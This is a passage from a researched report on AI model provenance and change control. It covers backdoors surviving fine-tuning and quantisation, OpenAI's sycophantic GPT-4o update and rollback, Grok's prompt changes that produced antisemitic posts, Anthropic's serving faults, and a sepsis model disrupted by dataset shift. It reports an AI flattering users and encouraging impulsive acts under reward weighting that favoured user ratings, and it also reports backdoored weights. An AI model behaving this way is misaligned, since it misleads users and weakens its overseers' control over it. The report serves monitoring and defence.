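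Traces of training data can also survive a lot of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues took a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters about halfway through its training. After another 70,000 steps, which doubled the total, they could still detect the order of the earlier data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. A base model trained on private records might therefore pass traces of them to its derivatives. These traces are faint averages over thousands of texts, though, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could recover any particular record.

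Backdoors are less predictable. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, so a lightly fine-tuned derivative is more likely to keep a backdoor than an extensively retrained one. Quantising can also trigger malicious behaviour, so a derivative can be dangerous even if its parent passed every test.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a derivative might not keep its parent's unsafe file format. Saving the same weights in a safer format removes the danger posed by the old format but would leave a backdoor in the weights.

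Tests that compare weights cannot detect distillation. A distilled model learns to imitate its teacher's behaviour with new weights, so Thakur and Khoury's method correctly finds that the two share no weights. The distilled model could still have learned bad behaviour from the teacher's answers. An operator investigating a behavioural flaw should therefore check which models produced the training data, as well as which model supplied the starting weights.

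An ancestry test can't show whether letter-sorter-4 is dangerous, so the insurer should test for the Alder-30B backdoor directly if researchers have published its trigger. If they haven't, a strong ancestry result is enough reason to suspend the model while the supplier explains where it came from. Wrongly suspending a letter sorter for a few days does little harm, so it requires much weaker evidence than publicly accusing a company of copying, as Ko did.

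Model ancestry will matter more in Naver's next government project. On 3 September 2026, the science ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a national AI model for cybersecurity, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Its members include the state nuclear power company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, and the Financial Security Institute. The ministry could contractually require the consortium to declare every borrowed component and to keep its training logs and checkpoints for inspection, since such records settled the Upstage dispute more convincingly than any similarity score could have.

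## Faulty changes to GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

A provider can make a model unreliable overnight with a bad change, even if the model's origin is undisputed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted irrelevant political claims in May and antisemitic abuse in July after changes to its instructions. Both companies had weaknesses in change control, the practice of reviewing, testing and recording each change to a live system so that staff can find and undo a bad one.

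### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Because all five kept the same name, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT worked as an alias, and users couldn't tell from it which version was answering them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's behaviour changed between versions within a few months.

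For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

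An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.56. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The difference matters for testing because engineers can catch one bad change by testing it separately, but they can catch a bad combination only by testing the finished model.

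OpenAI says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that one Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it.

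| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of maths, coding and conversation tasks | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who talked with the model | Some said it felt "slightly" off |

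None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers did not flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the results from users were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update's training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test even if its answers are worse. The testers' impressions were vague but independent of the training signal.

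A regression test would have been more useful. It repeats a fixed set of cases before every release to check that the new version hasn't broken anything that used to work. To test for sycophancy, engineers could ask the model about a false claim twice, once neutrally and once as the user's firm opinion, and compare the answers. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests only catch faults that somebody has thought of, which is one reason to keep human testers and take them seriously.

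Another precaution is a staged release, in which a provider gives a new version to a small share of users and adds more only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's A/B test was a first stage, but the company then moved everyone to the new version between 24 and 25 April and monitored it for the next two days. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, so limiting the update to 1% of them for a week would have exposed roughly 5 million people. This would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to stop the release over complaints while ratings were still good.

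OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to try new versions on volunteers first in some cases. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would announce such updates in future and list their known limitations.

An update in October 2026 suggests that OpenAI has kept at least part of the last promise. The company replaced the 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, with a 29 October version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's own safety document, the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. The score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and the score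 on the harder version fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

OpenAI released the new version knowing that it was less accurate. That may have been a reasonable trade-off for less flattery, but outsiders can't judge, because OpenAI gave the factual error rates only in a chart and published no comparison showing how much flattery had decreased. A useful change log would include what improved as well as what got worse.

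### Returning to the earlier GPT-4o

By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that the update's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on 29 April, so for part of that day the name GPT-4o referred to two models.

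The new prompt was the faster remedy, but it was another hurried change to a live system, while the earlier version had already worked for millions of people. Operators therefore keep a known-good state, a complete configuration that has worked in service and that they can still run. It has to include the system prompt as well as the weights, because restoring the weights alone would not fix an error in the prompt, such as the shop's £500 refund limit.

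### The unauthorised edit to Grok in May

According to xAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about other things. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

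xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). In a post he later deleted, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote about an employee who had changed Grok's prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

If these accounts are right, xAI had a rule against such edits but no effective way to enforce it. The usual solution is to make the system reject a change until a second authorised person has approved it. A malicious employee then needs an accomplice or a way around the system, and someone else checks a careless employee's edit. In the shop's record, J. Okoro alone approved both versions, and a second reviewer might have questioned the extra zero in the refund limit.

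After the May edit, xAI said it would stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review and would publish the prompts on GitHub. In July, US lawmakers wrote to the company to ask which checks it had actually introduced (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office). xAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

### Old instructions return in July

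The published prompts changed over the weekend of 4 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, compared the old and new prompts for Fortune (2025) and noted that the new one also instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. He could make the comparison because xAI now kept a public change log, a record of each version.

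On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a different change, in a statement quoted at length by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer intended to use.

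xAI's staff looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and observing what changes. They blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the combination made Grok match hateful posts in a thread instead of refusing to respond.

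Reviewing prompt edits could not have prevented this, because according to xAI, nobody edited the prompt. Code assembled Grok's instructions from several sources, and a change to that code brought the old text back. The shop's forgotten version 5 was the same kind of legacy vulnerability. Operators should therefore remove retired instructions from the running system and keep them only in an archive.

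Developers should also log the instructions in the form in which the model receives them. Before each request, a program could compute a hash of the assembled text, leaving out users' posts because they differ every time, and raise an alarm if the hash isn't on a list of approved versions. This could have alerted xAI on the night of 7 July, but its staff didn't notice the bad replies until the next morning.

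xAI was also slow to stop the damage. It says the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. on 8 July, at least three hours after its staff noticed the problem. The safest response to sudden abuse is to undo the most recent changes, or switch the bot off, and look for the exact cause afterwards.

### What outsiders could check

xAI knew much more about both episodes than anyone else did, and it had an interest in making them look accidental. Some of its claims can be compared with other evidence.

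| xAI's claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| An employee made an unauthorised edit in May | People saw the replies about South Africa, but only xAI's records could show who approved the edit |
| The July update was live for 16 hours | The timing fits the visible abuse and the pause in replies on 8 July |
| Old instructions caused the abuse | One of the blamed lines is missing from xAI's published prompts |
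| Grok was echoing users' extremist posts | Some of its Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget |

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it. Its absence is consistent with xAI's account, because xAI began publishing prompts only in May and could have stopped using the line before then, but nobody outside the company can confirm where the line came from. xAI updated the public log by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service.

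The weekend's prompt change is another possible cause. The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's prompts affected its answers and found that by 11 July they had shifted to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder. A change to the published prompt could therefore alter Grok's politics by itself, but this does not prove that it led to praise for Hitler. The two changes happened within days of each other and encouraged similar behaviour. xAI could have separated their effects by testing each change alone and publishing the results, but it described its experiments only in outline.

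Historian Angus Johnston also disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The old instructions may well have contributed to the abuse, but xAI's account of how they did so explains only some of Grok's posts.

Even an incomplete log can be useful. Later in July, xAI changed the prompt again because Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. From the log, Willison could identify the exact line xAI had added, which told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis".

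### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software affected customers, although the company had changed neither the weights nor the instructions. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another discarded likely words. The third, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

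Although the routing error affected a small share of requests, Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small samples also often miss rare faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as they did at first, a test of 100 requests has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one misrouted request. Even then, one poor answer in 100 would look like ordinary variation. Tests that skip the live routing system would never encounter the fault, so Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that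 serve customers.

The effect also depended on where a customer had bought access. At its worst, the routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An operator investigating a decline needs to know which version it requested and which platform answered each request.

Anthropic rolled back the change behind the lost words for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. This was sensible, because plausibly suspecting a change is enough reason to return to a safe earlier state. The routing fix took longer, with deployment starting on 4 September and finishing on Bedrock by 18 September, a day after Anthropic marked the problem as resolved in its public incident log,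 *Model output quality* (2025). Customers should check that a fix has reached their own platform.

After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic announced tighter controls. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools to make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce quality will go out gradually, after a soak period in which engineers watch for problems. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the public version, because differences between the internal and public versions had made one of the bugs hard to reproduce. These measures address the causes Anthropic identified, but only later results will show whether they work.

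### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only a model's future answers. Grok's existing posts stayed on X until somebody deleted them. According to CBS News, xAI said on 8 July that it was working to remove them.

Old outputs can also re-enter a repaired system through web search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one, and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the original posts, but discussion of them had spread across the web, and the company had to change the prompt again.

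Faults can also pass to later models through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards for such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and some of those answers became training examples for later models.

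OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor, although it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread in the same way. Developers who train on a model's outputs should record which version produced each example, so that they can remove the affected ones later.

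Other software may have adapted to the faulty version too. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples pays a provider for a model that scores each claim's risk of fraud from 0 to 100, and staff review every claim that scores above 70. An update then makes all the scores 10 points too low. After three days the insurer notices that its reviewers have less work and lowers the threshold to 60. A week later the provider rolls back the update without telling anyone.

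| Stage | Threshold | Claims reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70 | 100 |
| After the update | 70 | 40 |
| After the insurer's adjustment | 60 | 100 |
| After the rollback | 60 | 180 |

The rollback restores the correct scores but nearly doubles the reviewers' work until the insurer also undoes its own adjustment. The insurer also has a backlog of 180 claims that skipped a review they should have had, 60 a day for the three days before the adjustment. If it has already paid some of them, it may not get the money back.

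To find those claims, the insurer needs a log of which model version scored each one. Logging an alias is not enough, because the name would be the same before, during and after the fault. If the provider returns the exact version with each answer, the insurer should store it. Otherwise, it can score the same test claims every day and record the results, which would have revealed both the update and the rollback.

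### Pinning a snapshot or accepting updates

The insurer could have avoided the faulty update by pinning a snapshot, but a pin also delays improvements, including safety fixes.

| Event | Operator using an alias | Operator pinned to a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| The provider releases a faulty update | Receives it at once | Keeps the old version |
| The provider withdraws that update | Returns to the old version | Keeps the faulty version if that is the one it pinned |
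| The provider fixes a weakness in the weights | Receives the fix at once | Stays exposed until it changes the pin |
| The serving software develops a fault | Affected | Affected |
| The provider retires the snapshot | Moves to a newer version | Loses the service unless it has already moved |

Pinning a model version leaves known weaknesses in place for attackers to study, and a busy operator may forget about a pin for years. Accepting an update, however, changes the operator's product in ways the operator has not tested. The provider's tests may not help much, because OpenAI's did not measure sycophancy and no provider tests the insurer's fraud threshold.

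Pinning is the better choice for an operator whose software acts on the model's answers, as long as someone is responsible for changing the pin. That person should run the operator's own regression tests on each new snapshot, send it a small share of real requests, and then move the rest. Safety fixes need a faster process with a deadline, perhaps a few days, after which the operator either adopts the new version or restricts what the old one can do. Where possible, operators should keep safety filters separate from the model so they can update the filters immediately without changing the model's other behaviour.

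An operator with no tests and nobody to run them is probably safer using an alias, because a pinned version would go out of date. Even a well-maintained pin stops working when the provider withdraws the model, as providers eventually do and as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Pinning also relies on the provider being honest about which model it is serving, and outside tests can miss small substitutions.

Users of consumer chatbots generally can't pin a version or run regression tests, so the provider has to do this for them. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, keeping the previous version ready to run costs little compared with the harm from another day of bad answers. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a version it had replaced days earlier, and it could reduce that time by practising rollbacks.

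## A hospital sepsis alert switched off when its data shifted

Pinning a version protects an operator from changes to a model, but the data the model receives can still change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after the COVID-19 pandemic changed its patient population. Nobody has reported any change to the model itself.

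### What happened at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6 on its wards, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient because nurses said they were getting far more than they could handle.

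In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues blamed dataset shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is used on. They wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which made the alerts spurious. One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to switch off the alert.

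*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence for the rise in alerts. It compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Cancelled operations explain part of the rise, because they removed healthier patients from the wards. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of only 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from sicker patients or new ones.

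It is less certain whether the alerts were wrong, because Wong, Cao and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy. The hospital didn't need to know this before acting, since even accurate alerts are of little use if nurses can't respond to them.

The model had also performed badly before the pandemic. In a study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospital stays, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Drift monitoring would not have revealed these errors, because it compares a model's current behavior with its earlier behavior.

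Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee decommissioned the model, but the shutdown was temporary. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that Michigan and three other health systems used the original model for live alerts until they adopted version 2. Michigan's data on version 2 begin in November 2024. No public account appears to explain when the old alerts resumed, or whether anyone changed the model first.

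### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Drift can change a model's inputs, the rate of the outcome it predicts, or the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. A hundred have a fever, and 30 of those have bacterial sepsis. No patient without a fever has sepsis. A model learns that a patient with a fever has a 30% risk of sepsis. A virus then raises the number of patients with a fever to 300 without causing any more bacterial sepsis.

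The sepsis rate is still 3%, but the inputs have changed because more patients have fevers. The relation between fever and sepsis has also changed, and a patient with a fever now has a 10% risk of sepsis. The model sends three times as many alerts, and all the extra ones are false. If the relation had stayed the same, there would have been more sepsis cases along with the extra fevers, and the extra alerts would have been justified.

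| What changes | Medical example | How to detect it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New software records the same measurements differently | Compare inputs and scores with an earlier period | Within days |
| Outcome rate | Pneumonia becomes more common | Count confirmed diagnoses | After diagnosis |
| Relation | Statins lower the risk of heart disease for patients with the same history | Compare predicted risks with what happened | After outcomes are known |

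The software example in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* comes from an intensive-care unit that changed its data system. A mortality-prediction model suddenly became less accurate, and researchers fixed it by changing how they prepared its inputs. The supplement also describes a billing change that multiplied recorded cases of severe sepsis by 2.8 almost overnight. Reported deaths among these patients fell at the same time, which suggests that hospitals were recording more mild cases. An apparent change in the outcome rate may therefore result from a change in record-keeping.

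Slow drift is harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) examined a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more sepsis case and raise seven more false alarms than before.

### Waiting for the true outcomes

A hospital can count alerts on the day they occur, but it takes longer to learn which were right. Under the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a sepsis case needs a laboratory culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ damage, all within set periods. The last of these may come a day or more after a doctor first suspects an infection. Staff can't confirm that a patient never developed sepsis in hospital until the patient leaves.

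The hospital then needs enough cases to tell a real decline from chance. Michigan's part of the 2026 study included 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 11 a day, so it would take about nine days to collect 100 cases. If the model normally catches 60% of cases, it could easily catch anywhere from 50% to 70% of those 100 by chance.

The model's alerts can distort measurements of its accuracy. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that doctors act on predictions to prevent bad outcomes. When they succeed, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model may look more accurate than it is.

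A hospital also has to keep measuring performance the same way. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated version 2's AUC in two ways. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. A hospital that switched methods between reviews could mistake the difference for drift.

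### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved without waiting for outcomes. The analyst sorts patients into bins, such as low, medium and high scores, and compares each bin's actual share of patients with its expected share from an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the shares of low, medium and high scores were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 last year, and are now 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

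| Score | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

The PSI is the sum of the products, about 0.24. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. But the index doesn't show the direction of the change. If the expected and actual shares swapped places, so that patients were getting healthier, the PSI would still be 0.24.

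Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, although some set the upper cutoff at 0.2. The example would be a moderate change under the first cutoff and a major change under the second. These cutoffs are conventions from credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. They are not based on how much drift harms a patient, and they do not change with sample size.

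Sample size matters because two samples from an unchanged population will still differ a little. With k bins and samples of n and m patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and 100 patients in each sample, that is 0.18, which would be read as a moderate change even though the population is the same. With 10,000 patients in each sample, it is about 0.002.

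The published alert counts from the 24 hospitals show how a fixed limit can also react too slowly. With just two bins, patients with and without an alert, the PSI works out as follows:

| Weeks compared | PSI |
|---|---|
| Any two weeks before the pandemic | Below 0.002 |
| Three weeks before the first case, and the week starting 14 days after it | 0.03 |
| Three weeks before the first case, and the week starting 21 days after it | 0.10 |

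The change that nurses found unmanageable would barely have registered against the usual PSI limit of 0.1. A limit based on the hospitals' own ordinary variation would have triggered an alarm at least a week earlier. A single hospital's figures would vary more than these combined figures, and finer bins could give a higher PSI. Even so, hospitals should base their limits on past weeks when the model worked normally.

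A low PSI can be falsely reassuring too. If a new drug halves the risk for patients with the same symptoms, the inputs and scores stay the same, but every prediction becomes too high. The hospital can detect this only by comparing predictions with patient outcomes.

### Telling drift from an update or an attack

A sudden rise in alerts could come from drift, from an update the vendor didn't announce, or from poisoned data in a recent retraining, and the alert statistics alone can't show which.

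To tell them apart, the hospital needs a version log and a reference model, which is an exact copy of the approved version that updates can't change. It should also store a few hundred past cases with the scores the approved version gave them. Staff can then run the stored cases through the live model, and today's patients through the reference model.

| Cause of the rise | Live model on stored cases | Reference model on today's patients | Version log |
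|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Scores match | Alerts also rise | No new version |
| Unannounced update | Scores differ | Alerts stay normal | Change missing |
| Poisoned retraining | Scores differ | Alerts stay normal | New version just before the rise |

A retraining that went wrong by accident would give the same results as a poisoned one, but the log still shows which training data investigators need to examine.

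Like hash checks, these comparisons can miss a model poisoned before the hospital copied it, and they can also miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Someone who feeds false readings into the hospital's records would produce the same pattern as drift, so staff should also trace any changed input to the device or software that supplied it. An attacker might create drift deliberately to get the hospital to retrain the model on data the attacker has influenced.

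Wong, Currey and colleagues describe something close to a reference model in practice. After the four health systems switched to version 2, version 1 kept silently scoring the same patients. The researchers used this to show that version 2 was more accurate at every site, but running both versions could also help a hospital investigate a sudden change in alerts.

Version 2 was four different models, because each health system had fine-tuned it on its own patients. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

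### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices can't always retrain a model as soon as it drifts, because a significant change may need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

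- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, which covers a 2024 draft for devices in general, quotes the FDA's advice to include "only a few, specific modifications".
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*.
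- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. The manufacturer can then release a listed change without another submission if it follows the protocol and the device remains safe and effective. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, is a recent example. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, used a plan to add the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to a model that had previously analyzed only the scan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

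| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that any drop in performance with version 2 was less than 10 percentage points. Version 2 passed, but the study doesn't establish that it was better. A margin that wide could let a model deteriorate over several updates if the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before. The protocol limits this by also holding every update to the original device's minimum standards.

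Another weakness of the test is that its patient data dated from 2005 to 2018. Using the same cases for both versions is a good way to find a fault in the update, but these older cases can't show whether either version suits today's patients. A manufacturer also needs recent cases to check for drift.

Version 1 remains in use as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement (29 of the 300). A hospital's records should therefore show which version produced each result, since the same FDA authorisation covers both.

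Manufacturers keep the main record of changes. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, quotes the FDA's instruction that the manufacturer "should document the modification" specified in the plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* states that plans include labelling or certain notification requirements.

### How many devices have plans or monitoring

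Most AI devices don't have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found change plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports a later study, covering 2023 to 2025, that also found most manufacturers were not using plans, which it called a "missed opportunity".

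A manufacturer may have no plan because it doesn't intend to update the model or prefers to submit each change for review, so a missing plan doesn't necessarily mean poor safety. But without a plan, correcting drift could take longer. The median review time for the devices authorised in 2024 was 162 days, though a small update might take less time.

There is less evidence on monitoring, but it is also discouraging. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure. Hospitals may also monitor models without publishing the results, so the true rate of monitoring is unknown.

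Even a hospital that wants to monitor a device may not know enough about the people in the manufacturer's tests to compare them with its own patients. Almarie and colleagues found that only 26 of the 168 summaries reported those people's race or ethnicity, and 73 reported their sex.

Monitoring also has to be frequent enough to catch sudden changes. An example in *SMART* schedules a review every quarter, with a new validation if the outcome rate shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. These clear triggers are useful, but the alert rate at the 24 hospitals more than doubled within a month. Hospitals should check alert counts daily or weekly and leave the slower accuracy tests for the quarterly review.

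Nurses, not statistical monitoring, prompted the pause at Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report problems and telling them what happened to each report. This takes few resources and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure.

### Retraining, restricting, reverting or retiring

A hospital that finds a serious problem can pause the alerts while it looks for the cause. It then has four main options, each with its own risk.

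| Option | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for good | The new data may be scarce, mislabelled or poisoned |
| Restrict use | The model still works for some patients or tasks | Other patients lose its warnings, or staff ignore the limits |
| Revert | A recent change to the model caused the problem | The old version may have known weaknesses or suit the new data no better |
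| Retire | The model does too little good to justify its alerts | Staff lose the correct warnings too |

Retraining would have been difficult in April 2020 because few COVID-19 patients had known outcomes. A model trained on the first wave might also have become unsuitable once the wave passed. If software is recording the inputs incorrectly, fixing the software is safer than retraining the model on faulty data.

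A hospital could restrict the alert's use by raising its threshold, excluding some patients or limiting repeated alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts from version 2 but did not make them more accurate. Without silencing, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

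Reverting to an earlier version fixed GPT-4o because an update had caused the problem. Reverting would probably not have helped Michigan, since any earlier version of the sepsis model would also have predated the pandemic.

Pausing the alerts was probably Michigan's best choice. The model had caught only about a third of sepsis cases in normal times, so the hospital lost fairly little, though no study appears to have measured what happened to patients during the pause. Retiring version 1 permanently has taken longer. Version 2 outperformed it on every measure at all four health systems, yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

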